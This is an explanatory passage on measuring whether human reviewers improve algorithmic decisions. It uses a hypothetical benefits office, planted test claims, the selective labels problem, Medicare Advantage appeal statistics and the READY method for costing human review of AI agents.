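Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It occurred mainly in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Combinations also tended to outperform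 the better of the two when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI.

Later trials are consistent with this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The Dane County judge did not do measurably better with the recommendations than without them. The benefits office can't predict how its own reviewers will perform from an average over many different tasks, but the average does show that the office shouldn't assume a second opinion will improve decisions.

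The three-way comparison also helps to find the cause of a problem. Suppose the office gives the deferential team the 1,350 flagged claims, and then gives similar reviewers the same files and the same time, but without the label:

| Who decides on the flagged claims | Errors |
|---|---|
| Software alone, stopping every flagged payment | 950 |
| Reviewers who see the label | 677 |
| Reviewers who do not see the label | 300 |

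The third row shows that the label causes 377 errors, so the office should hide or change it. A manager who compared only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that human review works, since it removes 273 errors. If the reviewers without the label had made 700 errors, the label would not be the problem, and the manager should look at the reviewers' time, information and training.

This test covers only the flagged claims, so it leaves out much of the software's value, which lies in selecting which claims to review. To test the whole pipeline fairly, the office would have to give people without the software the same 60 hours for all 10,000 claims, which is less than 22 seconds each.

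### Scoring agreement as well as overrides

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right, so an obvious improvement is to score each one. That is still not enough, as the two invented teams show:

| | Independent reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags dismissed | 800 | 297 |
| Dismissals that were right | 95% | 96% |
| Flags confirmed | 550 | 1,053 |
| Confirmations that were right | 65% | 37% |

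The deferential reviewers look slightly better if they are judged only by their overrides. They dismiss a flag only when it is plainly wrong, so they are nearly always right when they do. Their failures are among the flags they confirm. The office therefore has to check a sample of both dismissed and confirmed flags, although managers may see less reason to investigate cases where the reviewer and the software agreed.

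### Planting known errors

Airport security can directly measure whether screeners catch threats. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats, such as weapons, into X-rays of real bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. This is meant to keep them alert as well as measure their performance, though the EDPS gives no figures on how much it helps.

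The benefits office could do the same by mixing test claims with known answers into the ordinary queue. Suppose it plants 30 wrong flags and a reviewer catches all of them. This doesn't mean that the reviewer never misses one. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, and misses are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is:

(1 − m)³⁰

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%, so a reviewer who misses nearly one wrong flag in ten would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. At that miss rate, the office's 950 wrong flags would lead to about 90 wrongful demands. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at roughly 3 divided by n after n tests without a miss, or 10% for 30 tests. To bring the limit down to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss.

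A reviewer who dismissed every flag would also catch all 30, so the office has to plant some correct flags too. The test claims should include difficult cases, because people who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones. The software must recognise the test claims after the review, so that nobody receives a letter about a fictional debt.

The office can also use planted claims to test how quickly people respond when the whole system breaks. It could leave a column of payroll data empty in a batch of these claims, then measure how long it takes for somebody to notice, report the problem and get the flags stopped. Few people in the heart-sound experiment mentioned such a failure without prompting.

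### What ordinary records leave out

Judging the pipeline from its existing records would be cheaper but incomplete, because an office learns the right answer only for some cases, and earlier decisions determine which ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so it can't tell from its records how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

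The benefits office has this problem at every step. It never learns whether the 8,650 unflagged claims were correct, and it seldom learns whether a dismissed flag was right. When it stops a payment, it finds out about a mistake only if the claimant appeals.

Suppose the deferential team has stopped 1,053 payments, 665 of them wrongly. About 12% of those wrongly stopped claimants, or 80 people, appeal, and all of them win. Another eight people appeal against a correct decision and lose. The office can accurately report that it reversed fewer than 8% of the stopped payments, and the claimants' lawyers can accurately report that 91% of appeals succeeded. Both figures are far from the actual share of stopped payments that were wrongly stopped, which is 63%.

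American health insurance has the same gap. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's insurance for older people, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

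The insurers reversed about 9.6% of all denials. Assuming every appeal reached the right result, the share of denials that were wrong is between 9.6%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, and about 98%, if none were. The true share is probably well inside that range, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the records aren't enough to determine it. Insurers may also have reversed some denials because of documents that arrived only with the appeal.

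In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and disciplined staff who departed from the estimates. They also alleged that the program had an error rate of 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

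UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient will need, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true.

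The 90% figure can't support the claim about the error rate, because if only 0.2% of people appeal, their results reveal very little about everybody else. But the low number of appeals isn't good evidence for UnitedHealth either, because people who are old, ill or recently out of hospital may not appeal even when the decision is wrong. Independent doctors could estimate the real error rate by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. To test whether staff decided for themselves, somebody would have to compare their decisions with and without the program's estimate.

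Random samples have limits too. Suppose the benefits office fully checks 500 unflagged claims and finds six overpayments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so the 8,650 unflagged claims could contain from about 40 to 225 overpayments. The EDPS adds that a sample finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and doesn't help people whose cases it leaves out. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. An office that does this has to adjust for the uneven sampling, or it will overestimate overpayments across all claims.

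### Testing an AI agent with its reviewers

Organisations tend to compare AI agents by how often each gets a task right by itself. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *READY or Not* that a buyer should ask how much human review an agent needs to reach the required reliability, and what that costs. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses.

The READY method has three stages. An agent first works through a set of cases with known answers. The tester then tries different rules for sending cases to a person and picks the cheapest one that meets the reliability target. Finally, the tester freezes that rule and applies it to cases not used to choose it. The last stage matters because a rule chosen for doing well on one set of cases will usually do somewhat worse on another.

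The team tried this on 750 cases in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also states how confident it is, which helps to decide whether a clinician should check the answer. Two of the 16 agent systems were almost equally accurate by themselves but needed very different amounts of review:

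| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases a person must review to reach 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |

If the organisation had 10,000 such cases, choosing Sonnet 5 would save 960 reviews. A ranking by accuracy would have put GPT-5.4 first.

Both review shares are surprisingly high for such a modest target. A reviewer who never made mistakes could raise GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 72.8% to 76% by checking about 12% of its cases, even if the cases were chosen at random. The extra review must therefore compensate for other problems, such as chance variation in the final test, reviewers' mistakes, or confidence ratings that point to the wrong cases. An accuracy of 76% would still be far too low for many decisions about people.

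READY can test some rules by replaying saved results, such as rules that have a person accept or reject a finished answer. Chatrath and colleagues note that if the person steps in halfway and changes what the agent does next, the tester has to run or simulate the whole process again. Replayed results may also be misleading because a new rule for sending cases to reviewers could change the reviewers' accuracy. The galaxy experiment suggested that people may judge the same case differently depending on which other cases they get. An office should therefore use READY to choose a rule, then test that rule with its own reviewers.

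### An audit of the benefits office

The benefits office could combine these tests in one audit before it sends any letters:

1. The manager writes down what the reviewers are for, how much worse a wrongful stop is than a missed overpayment, and what result would make the office abandon the model. If the office flagged nothing, it would miss 500 overpayments, so the pipeline has to produce a weighted total below 500.
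2. Staff who will not take part in the test establish the right answers for a random sample of 200 flagged and 500 unflagged claims. At 30 minutes for each flagged claim and 10 for each unflagged one, this takes about 183 hours, or five weeks of one person's time.
3. Each of the 200 flagged claims goes to two reviewers, one with the label and one without. Both get the new handoff record and the usual 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The 400 reviews take just under 18 hours.
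4. An analyst scores confirmations and dismissals separately, for each group. About 140 of the 200 flags will be wrong. If reviewers with the label confirm 28 of those, their true rate is probably between 14% and 27%, which is precise enough to tell independent reviewers from deferential ones.
5. The analyst adds the overpayments that the model missed, estimated from the unflagged sample, and compares the weighted total with the limit from step 1.
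6. If the manager changes the threshold, the record or the instructions in response, the office repeats the test with new claims.
7. After the launch, the office plants test claims every month and checks random samples of unflagged claims, dismissed flags and stopped payments that nobody appealed. Reviewers see their own results, and a named person has the authority to stop the letters.

Suppose the audit finds that the reviewers perform like the independent team. The office can then go ahead if the two errors are equally bad, but not if a wrongful stop is three times as bad as the other error.

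In that case, the reviewers would have to make fewer than 120 wrongful stops to get the weighted total below 500 with the same model and the same 140 missed overpayments. They would need to dismiss about 88% of the wrong flags instead of 80%. Showing them the claimant's comment and the pay periods might be enough. If it isn't, the office could raise the threshold and test again, or go on without the model.
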